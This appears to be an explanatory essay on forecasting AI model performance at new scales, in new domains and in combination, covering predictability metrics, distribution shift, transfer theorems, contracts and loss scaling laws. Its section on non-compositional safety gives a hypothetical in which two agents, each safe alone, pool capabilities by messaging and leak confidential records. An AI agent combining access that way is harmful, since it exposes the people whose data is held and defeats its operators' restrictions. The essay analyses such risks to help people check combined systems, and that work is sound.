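# Predicting how AI models perform at new scales, in new domains and in combination with other models

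## What it means for a model's performance to be predictable

An AI model's performance is predictable to the extent that people can work out in advance how well it will do under conditions where it hasn't been tested. Models are rarely used under the same conditions in which they were tested. A developer measures one version on one set of cases, and a customer then runs a different version on its own cases, often with other software attached.

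Suppose a neural network forecasts the weather. It learned from decades of observations, divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells 25 kilometres wide, and has predicted the next day's temperature well in tests. Four things may now change.

The developers of a weather-forecasting network may change its computational scale by training a bigger version, with more adjustable numbers, data and computation. Researchers count training computation in FLOPs, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The weather service may also run the network on cells 3 kilometres wide to try to capture individual thunderstorms. That changes the physical scale, which is the resolution, size, duration or intensity of the physical system that a model represents. Forecasting a hurricane stronger than any in the records would also be a change of physical scale.

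Oceanographers may use the network to predict currents, which moves it to a new domain. A domain is a field of application with its own kinds of cases, such as hospital records or legal research. A flood agency may pass the rainfall forecasts to a second model that predicts river levels. This is composition, which means connecting models so that one uses, checks or competes with the output of another.

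In everyday speech, "scale" can mean either a bigger network or a finer grid, so the two are easy to confuse. A finding that bigger networks forecast better is not evidence about forecasts on a grid with 3-kilometre cells. In each of the four changes, somebody has a result from the source conditions, under which the model was measured, and wants to apply it to the target conditions, under which the model is meant to be used.

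### Good performance and predictable performance

A model can perform well and still be hard to predict. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have an average performance of 62.5%. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, and car B's depends on fog. A forecaster needs to know both factors for cars C and D. Cars E and F show no simple pattern with either factor. Comparing averages would miss these differences, but a passenger can use them, for example by checking for fog before deciding whether to ride in car B.

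"Validity" is their word for whatever outcome matters, a correct answer, say, or a safe arrival. Expected validity is its average over the cases that come up. To define unpredictability they add a further task: for each case, forecast the probability that the system will succeed. In its simplest form, which already appears in the earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the definition amounts to this:

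unpredictability = the minimum, over all methods p̂ in F, of the average of S(p̂(case), outcome)

F is the family of forecasting methods that a forecaster has the resources to use, p̂ is one method in F, and S is a penalty for bad forecasts. Unpredictability is the average penalty of the best method in F. When the outcome is either success or failure, a common penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

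If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7 for every toss, and its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More computing power cannot lower it. Likewise, the best forecast for a car that fails at random on 37.5% of trips has an average penalty of about 0.23. If the car failed on just as many trips, but exactly when the fog was thick, a forecaster with a weather report could bring the penalty down to zero, while one without it would still average 0.23. How unpredictable something is therefore always depends on the forecaster's information and methods.

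Simply counting how often the forecaster is right would be a poor substitute. A classifier that guesses among five departments is wrong four times in five, so a forecaster who always says "wrong" is right 80% of the time without telling good cases from bad. (The 2026 version of the paper lists the predictability of such a classifier as 0.20, which doesn't fit its own definition.)

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability is not enough on its own, and the paper's proposal is to balance it against validity. A system with very high validity must also be highly predictable on average. If it succeeds on 99% of cases, its penalty for unpredictability is at most 0.0099, even if its failures are pure chance. However, a low average penalty doesn't much help someone who needs to know which case will fail.

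At lower levels of accuracy, a more accurate system can be harder to predict. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that includes navigation tasks for AI programs, an entrant named Sparklemotion was more accurate than one named Juohmaru but much harder to predict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for agents, which are language models that work in steps, using tools and reacting to what the tools return. The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases, each with a scoring rule. The agents attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, while a composite score for reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and self-assessment, rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent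 from run to run as larger ones. The size of the gap between the gains in accuracy and reliability is uncertain, because one benchmark had only 26 usable tasks and the weights in the composite score are a matter of judgement. Even so, the results count against the idea that greater capability automatically brings reliability.

### Averages and single cases

A weather service may want to know the typical error of its forecasts over next winter. Even a good estimate of that can be nearly useless to a pilot who wants to know how far off this afternoon's forecast for one airfield will be.

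*New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a set of language models that averages about 83% on two groups of questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question, and more of the variation in those results came from differences between questions. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from models getting the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Earlier results on a particular table question therefore allow a fairly good forecast of the next attempt, while earlier results on a logic question are less useful.

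NIST distinguishes a model's average accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its average accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are less certain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it, so some pairs of models that differ clearly on the benchmark don't differ clearly on the wider population.

The same distinction applies when models rate their own confidence. A model is calibrated if, for instance, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it completes than on the tasks it fails. A model that reports 70% every time and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so its reports predict its average success rate but can't show which tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had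 improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on their customer-service benchmark but not on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse.

Forecasts for single cases can be useful even when they are rough. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which a small separate model forecast whether versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, would succeed at reformatting messy data. Dropping every case with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which a system succeeds often enough and forecasts of its success are accurate enough. A mediocre system can be useful if its operators know these conditions and use it only within them.

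### What a testable prediction has to name

"The network will work well in the mountains" is too vague to test. A testable prediction specifies the system, the target cases, the measure, the tolerance and the confidence. For example, someone might predict with 90% confidence that version 2 of the network, given the weather service's standard inputs, will forecast next-day temperature at all Alpine stations above 1,500 metres from December to February with an average error of 2 degrees, give or take 0.3.

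*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes every evaluation by five fields: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. The object is the system being evaluated, and it is easy to get wrong. A language model that answers legal questions from supplied texts is a different object from a product that adds a legal database, a set of instructions and a lawyer's review, even if both go under the same name. Reynolds also requires the population to be a rule that admits or excludes cases, so a label such as "legal tasks" is not enough.

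A model's performance can be predictable on one measure and not on another. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller models that relate performance to computational scale, can forecast loss well. But users care about downstream tasks such as answering exam questions or writing code, and a good forecast of loss may not be a good forecast of performance on those tasks. Engineers have the same problem with simulations. The US National Academies point out in a 2012 report on the subject that the estimate of the maximum stress in a component may be much more uncertain than the estimate of the average stress.

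How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on its use. An error of 2 degrees in a temperature forecast is harmless when estimating a heating bill but dangerous when predicting black ice. Nobody can check a forecaster's confidence from one prediction, because a forecaster who is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten.

A good test keeps the result from influencing the prediction. A held-out test uses models or cases that the researchers kept out of the fitting. In a pre-registered forecast, the forecasters publish their prediction before the result exists. They should also report the extrapolation distance, which is how far the target lies beyond the fitted data (for example, 300 times more training computation). Often a single number can't describe this distance adequately. The National Academies warn that when a problem has many parameters, virtually any new case lies outside the region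 that past observations enclose.

### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a model is right on 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If 90% of a customer's cases are easy, the model scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2%. For another customer, whose cases are half easy and half hard, it scores 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60 = 79%. This change in the mix of cases is an example of distribution shift, a difference between source and target in the kinds of cases or in how cases relate to correct answers.

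The drop of 15.2 points is the share of cases that moved from easy to hard (0.4) times the gap between the success rates (38 points). *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that, for any number of groups, the effect depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups differ, and whether the shift is toward groups with more errors. A customer who knows both success rates and can count its own hard cases can compute the 79% without running the model, but the 94.2% alone isn't enough to compute it.

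The calculation works only if both rates stay the same. If the model gets only 50% of the new customer's hard cases right, the score is even lower.

| Share of easy cases | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 98% | 60% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% | 74% |

The score falls by 20.2 points from top to bottom, 15.2 from the changed mix and 5 from the changed rate. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for making a similar split on real data, between a change in which cases turn up and a change in how cases relate to correct answers. The method can compare that relation only for cases that occur in both places, so there is no old success rate to use for a type of case that only the new customer has. The success rate on "hard" cases can also change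 while the relation stays the same, because the label is coarse and the new hard cases may be a different assortment.

In practice the rates often change. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a model in Nebraska to predict from census data whether people have public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% overall and by 19.4% in a group that made up about half of the Louisiana cases. They also moved a model that predicts unplanned readmissions from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a group with about 42% of the patients. One cause was that the hospitals extracted the number of emergency visits from their records in different ways, which could not have been inferred from the old rates.

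Singh and colleagues looked for badly affected groups, so their groups aren't typical. But in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared shifts across five tabular datasets and found that changes in how cases relate to answers were the most common kind. Five datasets of one type are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding suggests that reweighting the old success rates often won't be enough.

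### Checking a prediction, and the evidence behind it

Engineers who depend on simulations check them in three ways, which the National Academies defined in their 2012 report. Verification establishes how accurately a program solves the equations of its mathematical model. Validation compares the model with reality for a stated use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction may be, and how often. Verification in this narrow sense needs equations or some other specification, and Zhou and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI models have none. For such models, a broader definition of verification is more useful, one that includes all the checking that supports a prediction.

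*Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (National Academies, 2025) keeps all three jobs for AI models in science. Verification includes checking that outputs respect physical conservation laws. The report also recommends that operators of high-stakes systems set acceptance criteria in advance for a specific task and operating range, and requalify the system whenever the data, model or operating range changes. Each of the four changes to the weather network would require requalification.

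Mathematical proof is the firmest evidence for a prediction, because its conclusion must be true if its assumptions hold, but those assumptions seldom fit a large network and messy data. Most of what people know about large models comes from regularities observed across training runs of increasing size, for example, or in a scientific model's errors on finer and finer grids. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that such regularities in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies on the Earth's surface and to the Moon's orbit.

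Behavioural experiments, in which researchers deliberately change one feature of the situation, can show what a result depends on. Statistical studies of many models show which properties usually occur together, but models from the same family are not independent data points. Experiments on connected models can expose failures that testing each model separately would miss. Observing deployed systems gives the evidence closest to the target, but only after deployment, and it mixes the effects of the model with those of its users and surroundings. For a narrow use, a direct sample of the target cases is often better evidence than a long inference from a benchmark. In an example from Reynolds, a law firm that scores its own reviewed memos doesn't need to settle whether the underlying model has general legal ability.

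It also matters when a prediction is made. A curve fitted after all the results are in deserves less trust than the same curve published before the last result existed. Nguyen distinguishes confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made beforehand, from exploratory research, which looks for patterns in results, and finds that exploratory work dominates in AI.

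## What can be proved about new scales, new domains and combined models

Many theorems about transfer are negative results, proved by constructing a case in which a model performs perfectly under the source conditions and badly under the target conditions. Such a case shows that source data alone cannot justify a prediction about the target. Positive theorems add an assumption that rules such cases out. The assumption is usually the most useful part for anyone who wants to rely on a prediction, because it is what they have to check.

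### Finer grids

A neural operator is a network that takes a whole function as input, such as today's temperature at every point in a region, and produces another, such as tomorrow's temperature. Users can get the output at any point, including between the training grid points. "Zero-shot super-resolution" means getting accurate values there without further training. Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*, write that neural operators "generalize across resolutions by design".

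However, Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that no design can guarantee accuracy on the finer grid. In their setting, the learner sees every input function in full, but sees the correct output only at N evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The test then uses a grid m times finer. The number a is a positive lower limit on the inputs, so every input function stays between a and 1. (The theorem as stated also allows negative inputs of at least that size, but the proof only works if all the values are positive.)

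Subedi and Tewari construct a family of operators that a learner can master on the coarse grid from a single example, with no error at all. But for any learning method, there is an operator in the family for which the mean squared error on the finer grid is at least

(a²/4) × (1 − 1/m)

The number of training examples doesn't appear in this formula, so more data cannot lower the bound. For a = 1, the bound is 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125 on a grid twice as fine (m = 2) and 0.25 × 3/4 = 0.1875 on a grid four times as fine (m = 4).

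In the proof, each operator in the family reduces the input function v to one number, the integral of x·v(x) from 0 to 1. It then multiplies this number by +1 or −1 at each grid point. A separate coin toss determines the sign at each point, which is then the same for every input. If the input is 1 everywhere, the integral is 0.5, so the correct output is 0.5 at some points and −0.5 at others.

One example is enough to learn every sign on the coarse grid, but it gives no information about the signs between those points. A learner that guesses 0.5 at a new point is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5. The best guess is 0, which has a squared error of 0.25. On a grid twice as fine, half the points are new, so this guess gives an average squared error of 0.125 over the whole grid. Many operators agree on the coarse grid but differ between its points,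 and no amount of data from the coarse grid can distinguish them.

Real temperatures don't jump at random between neighbouring points, so the theorem doesn't mean that super-resolution usually fails. It means that success depends on something besides accuracy on the coarse grid. Subedi and Tewari show that a smoothness condition called Hölder continuity is enough. A function w meets this condition if there are constants c and α, with α between 0 and 1, such that for any two points y₁ and y₂

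|w(y₁) − w(y₂)| ≤ c × |y₁ − y₂|^α

With α = 1, the function is never steeper than c. Smaller values of α allow sharper changes over short distances. If both the correct outputs and the network's outputs meet the condition, then for evenly spaced points on a line

error on the finer grid ≤ 2 × error on the coarse grid + (1 − 1/m) × 8c²/N^(2α)

This is because every new point lies close to a training point, and neither function can change much between training points. With c = 1 and 100 training points, the last term is at most 0.0008 for α = 1 but 0.08 for α = 1/2. Using 400 training points would lower these to 0.00005 and 0.02. Making the test grid even finer hardly matters, because the factor (1 − 1/m) never exceeds 1; the limit comes from how densely the developers sampled the outputs in training.

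On an uneven grid, every test point must be near some training point, and not too many test points may depend on the same training point. Subedi and Tewari give an example in which the training points are packed between 0 and 1/2, except for one at 1, and all the test points are close to 1. A network that is wrong only at the training point at 1 has a low average error in training but a high one in the test. A weather network that learned about a whole mountain range from one station would have a similar problem.

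Data from the coarse grid can't establish the smoothness condition either, since a function can look smooth at all the training points and still jump between them. The constants have to come from elsewhere, usually the theory of the underlying equations. For one standard test problem, the steady flow of a fluid through porous material, a classical theorem guarantees Hölder continuity away from the boundary, given some limits on the material. Solutions of the inviscid Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid without friction, can develop shocks, where the value jumps and the condition fails. Subedi and Tewari trained a network on this equation, and its relative error rose from 6% to 20% on a grid four times as fine. The condition is easier to check for the network itself. For Fourier neural operators, a common type, the learned weights give a limit on how steep the output can be.

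This suggests that the weather network might predict air pressure well between its 25-kilometre grid points but predict rainfall there badly. Air pressure mostly varies gradually, while a thunderstorm a few kilometres across can drench a village and leave every surrounding grid point dry.

Neural operators are designed so that their output converges to a single function as users supply the input on finer and finer grids, but that function can still be wrong. In Subedi and Tewari's construction, the learner already has the complete input, so this convergence is trivial, and the error remains.

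### New domains

A classical theorem about moving a classifier to a new domain comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from the email of one group of users and now has to work for somebody else. Let H be the set of classifiers from which the developers chose the filter, such as all linear classifiers. Then

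target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The distance d measures how different the two domains are, based on disagreements between classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source emails and some fraction of target emails, and ½d is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If ½d is 6 percentage points and λ is 4 percentage points, a filter that is wrong on 3% of source emails is wrong on at most 13% of target emails.

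The proof compares the filter with the best shared classifier, h*. The filter's target error is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on target emails. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source emails by at most ½d. On source emails, they can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

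Developers can measure the source error, because they have labels for the source emails. They can also estimate d without any target labels. The basic method is to pool emails from both domains and train a classifier to tell where each one came from: the worse it does, the closer the domains. (Finding the best such classifier is usually computationally intractable, so in practice this gives an approximation.)

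Nobody can measure λ without target labels, because it includes an error rate on target emails, and computing that requires knowing which of them are spam. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that bounds of this form seem to inevitably contain a term that can't be estimated. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the correct labelling rules in the two domains, which is easier to interpret but also requires target labels.

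*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no learning method can do without λ, however clever. In a version of the paper's example, 2,000 points lie on a line, alternating between target and source and starting with a target point. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point has the label 1. The available classifiers are thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right.

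Two thresholds disagree only on points between their cut-offs, and any such interval contains almost equal numbers of source and target points, so the distance term, ½d, is 0.001. A threshold to the left of all the source points makes no source errors but gets at least 999 of the 1,000 target points wrong. The bound still holds, because λ is 0.999, but someone who looked only at the source error and the distance would have expected almost no target errors.

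A small λ isn't enough either if the domains are far apart. Suppose the source emails are all in English and the target emails are all in German. Two filters may agree on every English email but disagree on the German ones. One of them may be excellent in both languages, but it's impossible to tell which from the English emails.

Many methods for handling distribution shift assume that only the mix of cases changes, while the relation between cases and correct answers stays the same. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that both arguments still fail under this assumption. The alternating points, for example, satisfy it because no point occurs in both domains. The researchers also show that a common remedy, giving more weight to source cases that resemble the target, can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available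 data.

Even when λ is small, it is hard to get a useful number from the bound. Developers who estimate d from a sample must add an allowance for sampling error, which grows with the flexibility of the classifiers in H. For linear classifiers with 99 input features and 10,000 unlabelled emails from each domain, the allowance in the theorem of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues is about 1.8 at 95% confidence, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 1. With a million emails from each domain, the allowance is still about 0.22. Large neural networks are far more flexible than these linear classifiers, so their allowance would be larger for the same number of emails.

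The bound is also only an upper limit, so a high value doesn't mean the filter will do badly. I would treat it mainly as a list of conditions a transfer must meet to be safe.

### Choices under new conditions

Some AI systems choose actions, and their operators want to predict what they will choose in situations nobody has observed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes a very favourable case, in which the system always picks the action with the best expected result according to its internal model of cause and effect. That model is exactly right about the effects of every action in the observed environment, and observers know what counts as a good result.

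Even then, the system's choices elsewhere may be unpredictable. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. It is then to treat patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to one particular level. Two internal models fit all the observations equally well but imply opposite choices:

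| Situation | Success with A | Success with B | Better treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed patients, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

Only 40% of the observed patients started with that blood pressure, and the two models make the same predictions for them. The second drug moves the other 60% to that level, where nobody has observed their treatment, so the models' predictions for them can differ.

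Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling out a choice when something outside the system fixes a variable in this way. In the simplest case, observers can rule out A if two shares add up to more than 1: the share of patients given B who had the new blood pressure and did well, and the share of patients given A who had it and did badly. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so they can't rule out A. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, neither share can exceed the proportion of patients who already had the new level, so this kind of prediction is possible only if more than half of the observed cases already matched the new condition in that respect.

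If observers know only that something about blood pressure has changed, they can't rule out any choice. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range of possible models, as does knowing the causal structure, for instance from biology. Weaker assumptions about the system widen the range. For example, B does 40 points worse than A in the worst case above, but 55 points worse if the system's internal probabilities may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance).

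The theorem covers every internal model that fits the observations, however likely or unlikely each one is. Training may well favour some of these models over others, so a forecaster could often guess right. But that is an empirical claim about training, and observing the system's behaviour in one environment can't establish it.

### Errors in chains and backups

Combining models raises a simpler question first: what do the success rates of the parts imply about the whole? Suppose a flood agency needs a rainfall model and a river model both to succeed, and each succeeds on 95% of cases. If they fail on the same 5% of cases, both succeed on 95%. If they never fail together, there are failures on 10% of cases and both succeed on 90%. If their failures are independent, the figure is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Longer chains leave much more room for failure:

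| Steps, each 95% successful | Lowest joint success | If independent | Highest joint success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

The lowest figures assume nothing about how the failures overlap, but they are a safe floor only if both success rates describe the same cases under the conditions in which the combined system runs. Suppose the developers tested the river model on measured rainfall, but in the combined system it receives forecasts, which count as successes if they are within 5 millimetres of the truth. If the river model succeeds on only 80% of the successful forecasts, joint success is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, well below the supposed floor of 90%. If small errors in the forecasts always made the river model fail, joint success would be zero.

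The first model's outputs are in effect a new domain for the second. The lower bound would still hold if a successful first step always reproduced the clean input exactly, but few models do this. The two models together can also give the right final answer more often than the first model does alone, because the second can correct some of the first one's mistakes.

Two models can also back each other up, so that the system fails only when both do. If each fails on 5% of cases, both fail on somewhere between 0% and 5%. The attractive figure of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% is correct only if their errors are independent. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the rate is

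0.0025 + ρ × 0.0475

A correlation of 0.1 raises the joint failure rate to about 0.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%, over ten times the rate for independent errors.

This can happen even if the models share no training data. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and each of two models fails on half of these and on no others. Even if their failures are independent among the hard cases, both models fail on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of all cases. We need experiments to find out how correlated the errors of real models are.

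These figures also assume that the system picks the right answer whenever at least one model gives it. When two models disagree, there may be no way to tell which is right. A more modest system sends every disagreement to a person. Then an error goes unnoticed only when both models give the same wrong answer, which can't happen more often than both being wrong.

### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

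A combination of safe parts can be unsafe even when every part works as intended. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents a system as a set of capabilities together with rules for gaining new ones. A rule might be that any system with capabilities u₁ and u₂ also gains f. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules to it can never produce a forbidden capability.

Suppose f is forbidden and the rule just mentioned is the only one. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, because the rule never applies to it. Two such agents, one with u₁ and the other with u₂, have both together, so the rule applies and they reach f. For example, one agent might be able to read confidential records but not send anything out of the company, while another can send emails but not access the records. If they can exchange messages, they can leak the records.

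The proof depends on at least one rule that needs several capabilities at once. If each rule needed only one, then one of the two agents could reach alone any capability that the pair could reach together. The framework also assumes that the rules are fixed, that agents never lose or use up a capability, and that combined agents pool everything they have. Restricting what the agents can pass to each other would break the last assumption and might prevent the leak.

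Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. Spera's contribution is applying it to AI agents. Another theorem in the paper, that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, is false in this example, because adding u₂ to an empty set yields one new capability, while adding it to u₁ yields two. The safety argument doesn't depend on that theorem.

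A minimal counterexample proves that something can happen but doesn't show how often it does. Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that involve several tools, and reports that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. But most such steps are harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so this figure is weak evidence of how often safe agents become unsafe together.

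The combined system can still be checked despite the theorem. Given a complete list of rules, a program can start with the combined capabilities, add whatever the rules allow, and repeat until nothing new appears. This is fast even for large systems. The hard part with language models is getting the list, since nobody can write down everything that two of them could do together.

### Guarantees that do combine

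Engineers have a method for deriving guarantees about a whole system from guarantees about its parts, which Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018) describe in the monograph *Contracts for System Design*. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). A component fulfils the contract if it provides the guarantee G whenever its environment meets the assumption A (*Pacti*, 2023). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

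Contracts make the problem with the flood agency's models clear. Suppose the rainfall model guarantees forecasts within 5 millimetres of the truth, assuming that its sensors work. The river model guarantees levels within 20 centimetres, assuming that its rainfall inputs are within 5 millimetres. The first guarantee implies the second assumption, so the combined system guarantees levels within 20 centimetres, assuming only that the sensors work. If the developers had established the river model's guarantee only for exact rainfall measurements, the rainfall model's guarantee would not satisfy that assumption, and the two contracts would not guarantee anything about the river levels.

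*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states the general rule. For two components with contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the combined contract is

G = G₁ and G₂

A = (A₁ and A₂) or not (G₁ and G₂)

Here each guarantee means that the component behaves as specified if its assumption holds. The second part of A lets the components satisfy each other's assumptions, so the outside world no longer has to provide whatever they guarantee to each other. The proof is that everything the first component does is consistent with G₁ and everything the second does is consistent with G₂, so everything they do together is consistent with both.

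The rule is compatible with Spera's theorem. The first agent in that example is safe only while nothing gives it access to u₂. A proper contract would have to include this assumption, and connecting the second agent violates it. Testing each agent alone leaves the assumption unstated, so it is easy to overlook.

Developers can also use contracts to tell when they can replace a component without rechecking the whole system. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) describes a safe replacement as one whose contract assumes less and guarantees more. A new rainfall model qualifies if it is always accurate to within 3 millimetres given the same sensors, but not if it is more accurate on average and occasionally off by 10 millimetres.

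Guarantees about learned models can rarely cover every run. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, therefore uses the probability that a run of the system satisfies a contract. If each of two contracts holds in 95% of the combined system's runs, both hold in at least 90%. If the final guarantee depends on both contracts and on an assumption about the sensors that holds in 97% of runs, it holds in at least 87%.

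Probabilistic contracts have two weaknesses. First, a run in which the assumption fails counts as satisfying the contract, so a component whose assumption is almost never true can score close to 100% even if it never delivers what it guarantees. Second, the probability applies only to a particular mix of runs. If the mix of inputs changes, a guarantee that covers every input within 5 millimetres still holds, but one that covers 95% of those inputs may not, because the new mix may contain more of the other 5%. Developers who test the river model on measured rainfall and then connect it to forecasts therefore face the same problem as before, even if they write the test result as a contract.

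Finally, somebody has to show that the assumptions hold in the actual deployment, and no proof about the components can do that. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on limits to what AI agents can do, gives the example of a spending limit. A proof can establish that the payments an agent records stay within its budget, but finding out whether the service it paid charged an additional fee takes evidence from outside the proof.

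## Predicting a larger model's loss from smaller training runs

As language models grow and train on more text, their loss, a measure of how poorly they predict text, falls along a smooth curve. Developers can measure the early part of the curve with little computation by training small models, then extend it to forecast the loss of a model trained with, for example, 300 times more computation. They rely on this observed pattern because they can't derive the larger model's loss from any theorem.

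At each point in a text, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.30 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 10%.

### From small runs to a forecast

Developers first train small models of different sizes at each of several computation budgets. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens, so at a fixed budget a larger model trains on fewer tokens. For each model, developers try several settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and keep the best run.

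Next they fit a formula to the measured losses. The most common one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The developers fit the formula by choosing the constants E, A, B, α and β so that its results come as close as possible to the small models' losses. They then put in N and D for the large model, write down the predicted loss, train the model and compare its actual loss with the prediction.

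If they always split their computation C in the best way between model size and data, the formula simplifies to

L = E + k/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

The best N then grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are equal, the best way to use 100 times more computation is to train a model 10 times larger on 10 times more text.

### The dispute over model size and data

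Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues popularized this approach with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which showed that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that model size should grow much faster than data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the two should grow at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who had followed the earlier advice had therefore trained models that were too large for their data. The 2022 paper is usually called the Chinchilla study, after the model it introduced.

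According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), later work traced the conflict to three choices of method, which were whether to count embeddings as parameters, how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune hyperparameters separately at each size. These choices mostly affect small models. An embedding table stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the table makes up about 6% of a model with 6.7 billion parameters, but in a model with only a few million other parameters, it would contain more parameters than the rest of the model. Small distortions in the smallest models' results then change the slope of the whole fitted curve.

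The best split is also hard to find because loss changes so little near it. With the exponents from Hoffmann's fit (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), doubling the model from its best size and halving the training text raises the loss above the floor by only about 2%. A study can therefore be far off about the ideal model size and still forecast loss well. The fitting method alone can cause errors in the estimated size. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a popular method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each budget, gives biased estimates even on artificial data with no noise. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that the bias amounts to 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

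### Why loss is easy to extrapolate

Suppose the best loss is 2.60 at 10^20 FLOPs and 2.44 at 10^21, and the developers want a forecast for 10^23. Two measurements can't determine three constants, so they have to assume a value for the floor, E. If E is 1.8, the excess above the floor fell from 0.80 to 0.64, so ten times more computation multiplied it by 0.8. Two more tenfold increases in computation would bring the excess to 0.64 × 0.8² = 0.41, so the forecast is 2.21.

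| Assumed floor | Excess at 10^20 | Excess at 10^21 | Forecast for 10^23 | Forecast for 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.21 | 2.01 |
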